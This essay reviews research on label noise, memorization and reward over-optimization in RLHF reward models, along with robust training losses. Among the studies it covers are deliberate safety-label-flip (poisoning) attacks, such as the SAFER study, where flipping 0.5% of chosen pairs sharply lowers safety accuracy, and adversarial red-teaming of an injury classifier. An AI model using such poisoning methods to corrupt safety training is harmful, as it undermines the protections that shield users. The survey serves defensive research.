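*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that 15% label noise lowered the true reward for every training method tested. Even with this noise, a method that discourages responses unlike those in the reward model's training data reduced over-optimization. In a separate test with human judges, ordinary reinforcement learning had improved the model by step 79, but quality had fallen sharply by step 158 even though the reward model's score kept rising. The other method improved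 the model throughout. These results support the claim that much of the damage comes from responses that the training data covers poorly, whether or not the labels are noisy.

Wen and colleagues' experiments are partly more reassuring. They trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models with different shares of labels randomly flipped, then used each in turn as the standard for true quality. They used the other models to choose the best of many responses. This caused almost no decline in true quality when the standard was the model trained with no flipped labels, but nearly all the other models caused a decline when the standard was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped.

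Neither case closely matches real training. All ten reward models were built from the same language model and mostly the same data, so they probably share blind spots that human judges don't have, which would hide some over-optimization. In the second case, the "truth" also contains quirks from its own wrong labels, which could make over-optimization look worse than it is.

The same study suggests that standard tests of reward models can miss the problem. Under reinforcement learning, a reward model's accuracy on test pairs had a correlation of only 0.61 with the trained language model's performance. Accuracy was a better predictor when the test pairs included highly ranked responses, as the theory in *Chasing the Tail* implies. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions stayed between 74% and 90% in every noise condition except fully random labels. This is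 only partly reassuring, because nobody trained a language model against those reward models.

Label noise could also indirectly make missing examples more dangerous. Flipping a quarter of the labels shrinks the gaps between scores, and a developer might compensate by lowering β from 0.2 to 0.077. But no rater ever judged the sedative suggestion, so its mistaken one-point lead might not shrink. In that case, the ideal trained model would suggest the sedatives 98% of the time instead of 1.5%.

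Together, the experiments suggest that random noise can worsen over-optimization, at least in small reward models. But they measure average quality, so they don't show whether noise makes rare, severe failures more common.

### When developers collect failures on purpose

Developers can collect new labels as the model changes instead of waiting for dangerous responses to turn up by chance. Zhang and colleagues call this the standard remedy for over-optimization, but say it is slow and expensive. It works if no failure before the next round of labels is catastrophic, which is an assumption of the low-stakes argument. Otherwise, developers need to find the failures before releasing the model, and then the labels on those failures matter a great deal.

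In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to block any continuation of a story in which a character was injured. Contractors then wrote or edited passages that described an injury but still got past the classifier, and the researchers added these to the training data. The final data included about 19,000 such passages and their paraphrases. The training increased the time contractors needed to find a new failure using an editing tool from about 13 minutes to about 26.

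The collected failures were much harder to label than ordinary passages. Two labelers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary test passages but 10.2% of the adversarial ones. If the labelers erred independently, each was wrong on about 0.2% of ordinary passages and 5.4% of adversarial ones. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real ambiguity, because contractors often got past the classifier by writing about injuries that were borderline or only implied.

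The researchers took some precautions against missed injuries, the more dangerous kind of labeling error. Labelers could answer "Unsure", which counted as an injury in training, and unresolved ties went to the more cautious label. But 89% of the training passages had only one label, so nobody would have noticed most mistakes.

Labeling errors also make very low failure rates hard to measure. Ziegler and colleagues tested their classifiers on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 described injuries, and each classifier missed only two or three. At an error rate of 0.2%, a single round of labeling would have produced about 200 wrong labels, far more than the misses. They therefore collected two labels for every test passage and a third when those disagreed. Even so, when they reread the four passages that at least one classifier had missed, they considered only one a clear injury. A misunderstanding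 with the labeling company had also removed the "Unsure" option from the test, so many borderline adversarial passages counted as injuries.

Ziegler and colleagues did not test how many of the remaining failures came from wrong labels, and some of their evidence points to missing examples instead. In about an hour with the editing tool, one researcher produced a passage in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, and the classifier failed to flag it. Passages that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of these weaknesses had been there from the start. The project fell short of its original aim, which according to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* was a system that never produced an injurious continuation, as far as the team could tell.

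The claim that missing examples matter more than wrong labels is most convincing before developers look for failures. Once they find a failure and add it to the data, the model's behavior in similar cases may depend on a single label, which labelers are more likely to get wrong than an ordinary one.

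## What reward models memorize, and where label errors fall

A single wrong label can determine how a model treats a rare, dangerous prompt only if the reward model memorizes that label. Such labels deserve special concern if raters also make more mistakes on dangerous prompts than on ordinary ones. Researchers have begun to test both premises on real preference data, and neither holds without qualification.

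### Measuring memorization in a reward model

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova applied Feldman's measure of memorization, which they call counterfactual memorization, to preference pairs. A pair's score is the average probability that reward models trained on the pair give to the user's choice, minus the average for models trained without it. If those averages are 95% and 40%, the pair scores 0.55.

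The researchers used two datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the responses. PRISM contains about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users, who scored responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. The English part of Community Alignment contains 137,000 pairs, with all responses from one model. For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models with 1 billion parameters on overlapping subsets, so that each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. They kept each user's pairs together to stop a model from learning a held-out user's tastes.

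Strongly memorized pairs were rare. To find out what set them apart, the researchers described every response by 84 features, such as its length, its tone and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' information about users and models, then trained a small network to predict each pair's memorization score. The network accounted for 39% of the variation in scores in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

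### Strong preferences and dataset quirks

One of the best predictors was the margin, meaning how strongly the user preferred one response to the other. Reward models that had trained on a large-margin pair were much more likely to get it right, but a large margin hardly helped them with pairs they hadn't seen. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because they think a good reward model would learn general rules for clear-cut pairs and memorize only difficult ones.

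The result is less clear than it sounds. In PRISM, the training loss took the margin into account, which directly pushed the models to treat large-margin pairs differently. The margin mattered even more in Community Alignment, where the loss didn't include it, but the researchers could estimate the margin only for prompts that several users had answered. Large-margin pairs were also easy for the users, but not necessarily for a reward model. Under Feldman's theory, a reward model should memorize a strong preference that it can't predict from the rest of the data.

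Other memorization had little to do with the quality of the responses. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which models had written the responses. The reward models learned to recognize the style of models that users generally liked, then memorized the cases where a user preferred a less popular model. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users wrote about similar topics to other users, in similarly good English, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment round. The reward models seem to have memorized something about that round.

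These findings weaken the long-tail account in one respect. Feldman argues that memorizing a rare example is worthwhile because it can help with similar cases later, but what a model memorizes about a recruitment round or the style of one of 21 chatbots is of little use elsewhere. However, none of the features measured how rare a prompt was, so the study doesn't show whether reward models memorize rare prompts more than common ones. It also didn't identify wrong labels, and it measured only how training on a pair affects that pair, not the effect on later prompts, which is how a wrong label does harm.

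If reward models do memorize large-margin pairs more readily, a labeling error on a clear-cut pair could be worse than one on a close call. A rater who means to give a refusal 100 and a poison recipe 1, but swaps the scores, creates a large-margin pair of the kind these models fit most closely.

Experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model can reveal such patterns, but not how much a commercial reward model memorizes. The researchers trained only about 2% as many parameters as the model contains, a shortcut that usually reduces memorization. On the other hand, they made three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one. A 3-billion-parameter model memorized slightly more of PRISM and showed the same overall patterns. The researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

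### Refusals as exceptions

The results on refusals are more directly relevant to dangerous prompts. When users in PRISM preferred a response that complied with a request over one that didn't, the reward models usually predicted the choice, even without training on the pair. They did worse when users preferred a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models generalize naturally to compliance but have to memorize refusals.

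Their detailed results support a slightly weaker conclusion. Memorization was high when the preferred response contained a disclaimer or a comment about itself, such as a mention that it came from an AI. The effect was much smaller for outright refusals, because training on those pairs helped less. Under 2% of PRISM's pairs, and almost none of Community Alignment's, contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Many of PRISM's conversations were also about values or controversial topics, where a refusal is often unhelpful. A dataset full of requests for poison recipes might instead teach a reward model to prefer refusals.

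Still, the pattern fits the earlier argument about exceptions, since refusals are exceptions to a general rule of compliance. The same happened with length. The reward models predicted that users would prefer longer responses, and in many of the most strongly memorized pairs in PRISM, the user had chosen a very short one.

Rarity alone didn't determine what the models had to memorize. About 1% of PRISM's pairs had one non-English response, and when users preferred that response, the reward models got the pair right only after training on it. Pairs in which one response broke a content policy were even rarer, yet the models classified them unusually well, even without training on them. The detailed results suggest this was mainly because users had sometimes preferred the response that broke the policy, which matched the models' general preference for complying with requests.

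Noisy labels may push a reward model back toward these simple rules. Wu swapped half of the labels in HH-RLHF, which left no information about which response was better. The resulting reward model ranked responses by length rather than at random. If the labels on dangerous prompts are too noisy to teach a reward model when to prefer a refusal, it may therefore favor a long, compliant answer.

### A second pass over the data

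Cohere reports much stronger memorization in *Command A* (2025), which describes its 111-billion-parameter language model. The company says reward models memorize so much that their performance collapses on a second pass over the same data, so it made only one pass over the roughly 4 million examples in the first stage of its reward-model training.

The report gives no figures for the collapse. In the 1-billion-parameter models, two extra passes lowered accuracy on held-out pairs only slightly, from 65% to 63% in PRISM and from 72% to 69% in Community Alignment. The difference could come from model size, the shortcut that Verhoeven and colleagues used, or the data.

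Cohere's experience shows that reward models can memorize enough to do serious damage, which gives developers a reason to stop training after one pass. A model trained this way has less opportunity to fit any particular wrong label, so Feldman's theory, in which a learner can follow every lone label completely, may overstate the effect of a single error in practice.

### Do raters make more mistakes about danger?

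The passages that Ziegler and colleagues found hard to label were adversarial, and many were borderline. In a much larger audit, the results for labels on plainly dangerous requests were different.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response in two popular datasets was safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the "chosen" response was unsafe in 82.2% of 43,452 pairs. In HH-RLHF, the "rejected" response was safe in 87.2% of 49,388 pairs. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs.

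Raters for PKU-SafeRLHF had to choose the safer of two responses, so when both are harmful, the correct choice is the less harmful one. A label can therefore be correct even though the response it favors should never reach a user, which is why the 82.2% isn't a noise rate. The audit's published totals are enough to calculate how often each combination occurred.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
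|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |

When exactly one response was safe, the label favored the unsafe one about 2% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF and about 19% of the time in HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues likewise flagged only 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF's labels, although they used a different method and a different kind of label. Raters who are asked about safety seem to make few mistakes when one response is plainly dangerous and the other isn't.

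The higher figure for HH-RLHF probably comes as much from raters answering a different question as from careless rating. Kumar and colleagues explain that the dataset's labels often express helpfulness. In one example, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the label favors "Sure, what's your question?" over a refusal. A rater judging only helpfulness could reasonably choose that response, but training on the pair as safety data teaches the model to prefer it to a refusal.

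The audit also has limits. Two of the researchers checked 200 responses from their trained models by hand. GPT-4o-mini had classified 100 of these as safe, but the researchers considered 13 of those 100 unsafe. A few such mistakes could account for all of the 0.3%. The judge also looked for dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment, so it would probably have passed a polite but false assurance that two medicines are safe together. Raters are most likely to miss that kind of mistake too. The audit therefore counts against the claim that labels on dangerous prompts are noisier in general, but not against the narrower claim that they are noisier when the danger is hard to see.

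The larger problem with PKU-SafeRLHF is that about four in five of its pairs contain no safe response. Such pairs can teach a reward model to score vague instructions for a crime above detailed ones, but they include no example of a refusal ranked above either.

### Rare kinds of harm after cleaning

Kumar and colleagues then trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on the cleaned pairs. Other developers had already removed the models' built-in safety training. The researchers tested the models on harmful requests from three public benchmarks and sorted the requests into categories. After ordinary DPO, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of requests in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in the other categories. The table shows some of the categories.

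| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Rare categories did worse on average, even though the researchers had filtered out pairs in which the label favored an unsafe response. But the rarest category had no failures, perhaps because those requests are easy to recognize even without safety training. Requests for professional advice are harder to sort into acceptable and unacceptable, however common they are in the data. The experiment can't separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of a category's difficulty.

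Wrong labels did not cause most of these failures. The researchers also trained the models on the same pairs from easiest to hardest, updating the reference model between stages. Without any change to the labels, harmful responses fell to 7.5% in the rare categories and 4.4% in the others, a reduction of about three quarters in each group.

### Adding noise and checking safety scores

A more direct approach is to corrupt the labels on purpose and see whether safety suffers more than other abilities. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the ratings in a general preference dataset with random ones, which allows this comparison. The ratings used a seven-point scale, so a random rating reverses a real preference three times in seven. The table gives accuracy on three parts of RewardBench and on the safety questions of a second test, RM-Bench.

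| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed (approx.) | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Safety (RM-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 94.1% | 80.4% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 93.0% | 72.2% | 88.5% | 83.9% |
| 50% | 21% | 89.4% | 61.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% |
| 75% | 32% | 87.2% | 72.4% | 74.3% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 43% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 48.0% | 39.8% |

With up to half of the ratings replaced, safety scores on RewardBench held up much better than reasoning scores. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal that survives the noise. At 75%, however, safety fell 15 points below its original score, while reasoning fell 8. On RM-Bench, safety lost more than mathematics and coding at every noise level up to 75%, but the model had originally scored only 56% in mathematics and 52% in coding, so those scores had little room to fall.

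The reasoning scores are too erratic for close comparisons. The model scored 67% after training on ratings that contained no information, which was higher than its score when half the ratings were intact. These results show no sign that moderate random noise is especially damaging to safety, but only a large effect would be detectable. The safety scores also cover the subject broadly, without separating rare dangers from familiar ones.

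### Flipping half a percent of the labels

Noise does far more damage when it falls on particular pairs. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret, to look for features whose activity differed between chosen and rejected responses. They selected 32 safety-related features with the help of GPT-4o.

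The researchers used these features to rank the pairs by how strongly each one taught the reward model to prefer safe behavior. They flipped the labels of the highest-ranked pairs, trained new reward models and measured their accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions.

| Labels flipped | 1B, random pairs | 1B, top-ranked pairs | 3B, random pairs | 3B, top-ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
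| 0.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% | 94.7% | 86.9% |
| 1% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 2.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% | 93.9% | 82.2% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 71.8% | 93.9% | 75.1% |

Flipping about 500 well-chosen labels lowered safety accuracy by 8 or 9 points, while flipping about 5,000 at random lowered it by at most 1 point. Flipping the top-ranked pairs hardly changed accuracy on ordinary chat, so a developer who checked only chat quality would have missed the drop in safety accuracy.

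Shi and colleagues chose the pairs for the strength of their safety signal, not the rarity of their prompts, so the experiment does not prove that a few errors on high-stakes prompts are especially harmful. The flips all pushed against the same 32 features, so they formed a consistent error that the model could learn and apply elsewhere. The experiment therefore supports the view that consistent errors matter most. It is also close to a worst case, since careful raters are least likely to mislabel the clearest pairs, though a malicious rater might target them.

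The same ranking could help clean a dataset. Removing the 4% of pairs at the bottom raised safety accuracy to 94.2% in the smaller model and 96.5% in the larger one, slightly more than removing random pairs did. Removing more pairs did not improve accuracy further. The researchers suspect that heavier filtering also removes rare but informative borderline cases.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to add random label errors at the same rate to rare and common prompts and then measure the damage to each. The results from Kumar and colleagues show that such a test would have to separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. If fraud were rare in the data and hate speech common, greater damage on fraud could simply mean that fraud is harder. Each kind of prompt would therefore have to be rare in some training runs and common in others, with and without noise.

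Ordinary benchmarks can't replace this experiment, partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but its preference changed on 11% of test pairs. About 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Retraining on the original labels might also have changed some preferences, so noise may not explain all of the reversals. Even so, a stable score doesn't mean that the model still prefers the same response to a particular dangerous prompt.

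Very low failure rates create a further problem. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate above p with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, which requires about

n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

trials without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that means about 300,000 trials. A benchmark with 1,000 prompts and no failures can rule out only rates above about 0.3%.

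Comparing two models takes even more data. If label noise doubled the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, researchers would need about 2.3 million responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Errors in judging responses could also far outnumber the real failures, as in Ziegler and colleagues' tests.

The missing experiment is practical for known dangers, because researchers who know which prompts to test need a manageable number of them. Suppose all the failures occur in crisis conversations, which make up 0.1% of use. An overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is then 1 in 100 among crisis conversations. About 300 crisis prompts without a failure would rule out a rate above 1 in 100, and about 2,300 per model would usually reveal a doubling of that rate.

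### Forecasting failures before they appear

To anticipate dangers that developers haven't thought of, researchers have tried to predict rare failures from more common ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts with the probability that a model gives an undesirable response to each test prompt. It then uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, to predict the highest such probability when the model receives many more prompts.

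*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar idea. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose risk of a harmful response is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if one prompt in 10,000 has a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that a set of 10,000 prompts will include at least one such prompt. The method predicted such chances reliably when the researchers estimated risks on 30% of 7,725 prompts and tested its forecasts on the rest. However, all the prompts came from 309 questions and their paraphrases, and the test set was only a little over twice as large as the set used for estimation.

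The 2025 forecasts covered a wider range, up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had evaluated. But they too assumed that users would send the kinds of prompts found in the test set. Developers could use such forecasts to compare models trained on clean and noisy labels without waiting for millions of responses. The comparison would work best if noise raised the risk gradually across many prompts. If one wrong label affected only questions about St John's wort and antidepressants, and the test set contained no such question, the forecast would have no data from which to predict the failure.

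## Whether robust losses protect rare cases

Developers who can't tell which labels are wrong can still train with a robust loss, an objective altered to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Researchers have proposed many of these, usually with better average results on noisy data. But a rare prompt has only one or two labels. Giving a lone label full weight teaches the model a mistake whenever that label is wrong, while reducing its weight may keep the model from learning from the only correct example of an exception, such as a user who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller after saying that they no longer want to live.

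### Correcting the loss on average

One approach subtracts the effect that errors have on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips with the same known probability ε. Let L(A, B) be the ordinary DPO loss for a label that prefers response A to response B. When the observed label prefers A, they replace this loss with

[(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε).

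At ε = 0.25, this equals 1.5 L(A, B) − 0.5 L(B, A), so the observed label gets a weight of 1.5 and its reverse gets a weight of −0.5.

Suppose A really is the better response. Three times out of four the label is right, and the loss is 1.5 L(A, B) − 0.5 L(B, A). One time in four the label is wrong, and the loss is 1.5 L(B, A) − 0.5 L(A, B). On average, the weight on L(A, B) is 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1, and the weight on L(B, A) is 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0. The average equals the loss on clean labels, so statisticians call the corrected loss unbiased. With enough data, the correction undoes the shrinking of score gaps that random flips cause. It doesn't make the labels more informative, and Chowdhury and colleagues find that noise still increases the number of labels needed by about the same factor as in a simple vote count.

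When a prompt has only one label, there are no other labels to average out an error. If that label is wrong, both terms of the corrected loss favor the worse response. In ordinary DPO, the push from a pair is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the observed label. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to this factor. At ε = 0.25 it adds 0.5, which doubles the push toward the worse response when p = 0.5. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so training still moves faster in the right direction on average.

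The extra push also doesn't fade. Ordinary DPO pushes less and less as the model fits a label more closely, while the corrected push never falls below 0.5. Contrary labels on similar pairs limit it on common prompts, but nothing limits it on a prompt with only one label.

A second label helps only if both labels are right. At a noise rate of 25%, two independent labels are both right 56% of the time and both wrong 6% of the time. They disagree the other 38% of the time, in which case the corrected loss equals the ordinary one.

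The correction makes systematic errors worse. If a share q of raters prefers a response, the corrected loss trains the model as if the share were (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the earlier example, 70% of raters preferred a polished but false reassurance about two medicines. With ε set to 25%, the loss trains the model as if 90% had preferred it, and the reassurance's score lead grows from 0.85 to 2.2 points.

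### Correction and smoothing with few labels

Liu worked out when this kind of correction improves on a model that reproduces an item's l labels in proportion. Correction moves the model toward the majority. Liu proves that this reduces the model's error with probability at least

1 − exp(−2l(1/2 − ε)²),

leaving aside cases where the labels are already unanimous and right. At ε = 0.25, the bound is 96% for 25 labels, 46% for five and 12% for one. The true chances are better than that, because correction goes wrong only when most of the labels are wrong, as in the majority-vote table.

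When a rare case has three labels and one is wrong, the uncorrected model gives the wrong answer 33% of the time, and correction at ε = 0.25 lowers this to 17%. If two are wrong, correction raises the error rate from 67% to 83%. If the case has only one label and the model fully memorizes it, the model learns the same answer with or without correction.

Liu also identifies a gap in the argument from unbiasedness. The proof averages over the labels raters might have given while holding the model's predictions fixed. But the predictions of a model that memorizes its labels depend on which errors occurred, so the proof doesn't guarantee that correction will help such a model.

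Label smoothing is a more cautious alternative. Instead of subtracting the reversed loss, it adds some of it:

(1 − ε) L(A, B) + ε L(B, A).

Training then stops raising the probability the model gives the observed label once it reaches 1 − ε. Liu considers this the safer choice when an item has few labels, because it helps somewhat even if the item's only label is wrong.

Smoothing also makes the classifier fail in some cases where the label is right. At ε = 0.25, a classifier that fits a smoothed lone label follows it 75% of the time. If the label is wrong, the failure rate falls from 100% to 75%, but if it is right, the failure rate rises from 0% to 25%. Because three labels in four are right, the overall failure rate rises from 25% to 37.5%. As in the earlier severity calculation, that increase can be worth accepting for a label that permits something risky. But standard smoothing also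 weakens labels that forbid something risky, even though they are probably correct.

Label smoothing may also protect a language model less than a classifier. Smoothing at 25% limits the favored response's score lead to 1.1 points, but with a penalty strength of β = 0.1, that lead multiplies the odds of the favored response by about 59,000. If the label is wrong, a model that started undecided between the two responses would still give the wrong one almost every time.

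Developers who compare average scores may also reject smoothing. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. With the corrected loss, the mean sentiment score was 0.99, the same as with clean labels. It was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with smoothing. But every pair was meant to teach the same preference for positive reviews, so the test contained nothing like a rare prompt.

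### Estimating the noise in each pair

A single value of ε can't be right for every prompt if raters err more on some than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate a separate flip probability ε_x for each pair. A small model calculates it from the lengths of the responses, their probability under the language model and their implicit rewards. The loss is

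−log[(1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p)],

where p is the language model's probability that the observed label matches the true preference. The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing that label, whether it is correct or flipped. If ε_x rises above one half, training pushes toward the response that the rater rejected.

Replacing p with 1 − p and ε_x with 1 − ε_x leaves the loss unchanged, so a single pair can't show whether the rater was right or the label was flipped. The method has to find patterns of error across the dataset, using what the language model learns early in training. Xu and colleagues found this early stage important. With 20% of labels flipped in a dialogue dataset, accuracy was 97–99% when they trained the flip model first and 77–85% when they didn't.

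The flip model could work poorly on rare prompts. The proof that it converges assumes that the language model already predicts true preferences accurately, which is least likely where it has few examples. The flip estimate also does not depend on which response the rater chose, so a correct label and a wrong label on the same pair get the same estimate. If responses to a rare prompt use unusual wording, their low probability could raise the estimate even when the rater was careful.

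An earlier method, R3M, gives each pair its own adjustment. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, write the probability of the observed label as

σ(r(A) − r(B) + δ),

where δ is the adjustment for that pair, and add a penalty of λδ to the loss. A large δ can account for a wrong label without distorting the scores. The best value is

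δ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − (r(A) − r(B))).

Substituting this back into the loss shows that no pair's gradient weight can exceed λ, so R3M limits the influence of any label that contradicts the model.

The theory behind R3M assumes that wrong labels are sparse, with their number growing more slowly than the dataset. A constant noise rate of 25% breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also weak for rare prompts, because its error bound grows with the number of possible prompts and responses relative to the number of training pairs. If each prompt appears only once, the bound is too loose to be useful.

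The table compares how strongly one label pushes the model under each loss, calculated from the papers' formulas. It uses a noise rate of 25%, an estimated flip probability of 25% for the pair and λ = 0.25. A negative number means training pushes the model away from the label.

| Loss | Model 95% sure the label is wrong | Model undecided | Model 95% sure the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
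| Corrected DPO | 1.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Smoothed DPO | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Pair-specific flip estimate | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| R3M | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The first column of numbers matters most for rare prompts. Suppose the model has learned from common prompts to warn about drug interactions, and a rater prefers an answer that carelessly approves St John's wort. With the pair-specific estimate, that wrong label has only one eleventh of its usual influence. But suppose the model has learned to state the maximum dose of a painkiller, and a rater correctly rejects that answer for the suicidal user. This label also contradicts a confident prediction, so its influence is reduced by the same factor.

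Bukharin and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. R3M can treat correct data as outliers where the true reward changes abruptly. They say this doesn't improve learning there but helps everywhere else. Adding one sentence about suicide to a routine question about painkillers is likely to cause that kind of change.

### Leaving out labels that don't fit

SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, leaves suspicious examples out of training. It scores responses individually rather than in pairs, and it relies on optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. One set contains the responses with their labels, and the other contains the same responses with the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching labeled response i to prediction j is

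‖z_i − z_j‖² + loss(label_i, prediction_j),

where z is a numerical representation of a response's meaning. A match is cheap if the two texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the data, which works best at about one minus the noise rate. The examples left over have no influence on that training step.

An example doesn't drop out just because it is rare. It can match its own prediction at zero distance, so its mismatch is small as long as the model predicts its label. It is likely to drop out if its label contradicts the prediction and no similar example is a better match. Both the wrong label on St John's wort and the correct label for the suicidal user meet these conditions.

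Similar examples in the dataset may not help, because Pan and colleagues calculate the matches within batches. Performance peaked at 512 examples per batch. At that size, an example with four similar ones in a dataset of 100,000 would share a batch with at least one of them only about 2% of the time.

SelectiveRM's mathematical limit on the reward model's error covers only the examples the method keeps. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent with similar examples than wrong labels are. When most raters share a misconception, the correct labels are the ones that look inconsistent.

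Even so, SelectiveRM improved safety in practice. Pan and colleagues flipped labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, trained reward models on the noisy data, and used those models to train two 7-billion-parameter language models with GRPO. Another AI model then scored the language models' responses on three safety benchmarks, with higher scores meaning safer responses.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5, ordinary reward model | Qwen2.5, SelectiveRM | LLaMA2, ordinary reward model | LLaMA2, SelectiveRM |
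|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.727 | 0.745 | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| FFT | 0.217 | 0.268 | 0.784 | 0.820 |
| DAN | 0.658 | 0.684 | 0.782 | 0.795 |

All six scores rose, mostly by one to four points. These scores are better evidence about high-stakes behavior than a reward model's accuracy, because they measure what the language models wrote. They are weaker evidence about rare prompts, because PKU-SafeRLHF consists largely of dangerous requests, which made dangerous cases common in training. The scores also don't separate familiar kinds of harm from unusual ones.

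Trim-K addresses a different threat, someone who flips labels on purpose. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied a simplified language model that relies on a fixed set of features. In this model, flipping a label always changes the pair's training gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features. Developers can therefore calculate before training how much each flip could change the gradient. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest possible change, and a softer version reduces their weight.

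Trim-K chooses which pairs to remove without using their labels, so it removes correct and incorrect labels alike. If random errors affect 25% of labels, about three quarters of the removed labels are correct. The removed pairs are also the ones whose responses differ most, which could include many clear contrasts between a refusal and a dangerous answer. Losing those pairs could harm safety training. Shi and colleagues did considerable damage by flipping a few of the most informative safety labels, although flipping a label does more harm than removing it.

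Yang and colleagues tested Trim-K on 160,000 pairs from SHP, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured how far the trained model diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs that could do the most damage, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This was close to an ideal case for Trim-K, because those are the pairs it targets. When the attacker instead chose pairs to steer the model toward a particular target, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118, with both the trimmed and untrimmed versions penalized for moving away from the starting model. In smaller attacks on three datasets, the loss of good data and the bias from that penalty could outweigh the protection.

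Dropping poorly fitting pairs with a simpler filter can make a model worse on real data. Bukharin and colleagues trained a model with DPO, removed the pairs in which it didn't clearly favor the chosen response, and trained again. The win rate against the starting model rose from 57.7% to 62.6% on summaries of Reddit posts, but fell from 59.9% to 55.1% on HH-RLHF dialogues. The dialogues cover a much wider range of topics, so the filter may have removed more pairs that were unusual but correct, though nobody checked which pairs it removed.

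### Gains on artificial and real errors

The table gives some of the main results for the other methods and for SelectiveRM's reward model. The measures differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable between rows.

| Study | Data | Added errors | Measure | Ordinary training | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | HH-RLHF | None | Improvement in win rate over the starting model | 45.8% | 51.2% |
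| Xu and colleagues | UltraFeedback | None | Win rate, 1-billion-parameter model | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 40%, based on features of the pair | Win rate, 8-billion-parameter model | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Bukharin and colleagues | HH-RLHF | None | Win rate | 59.9% | 64.1% |
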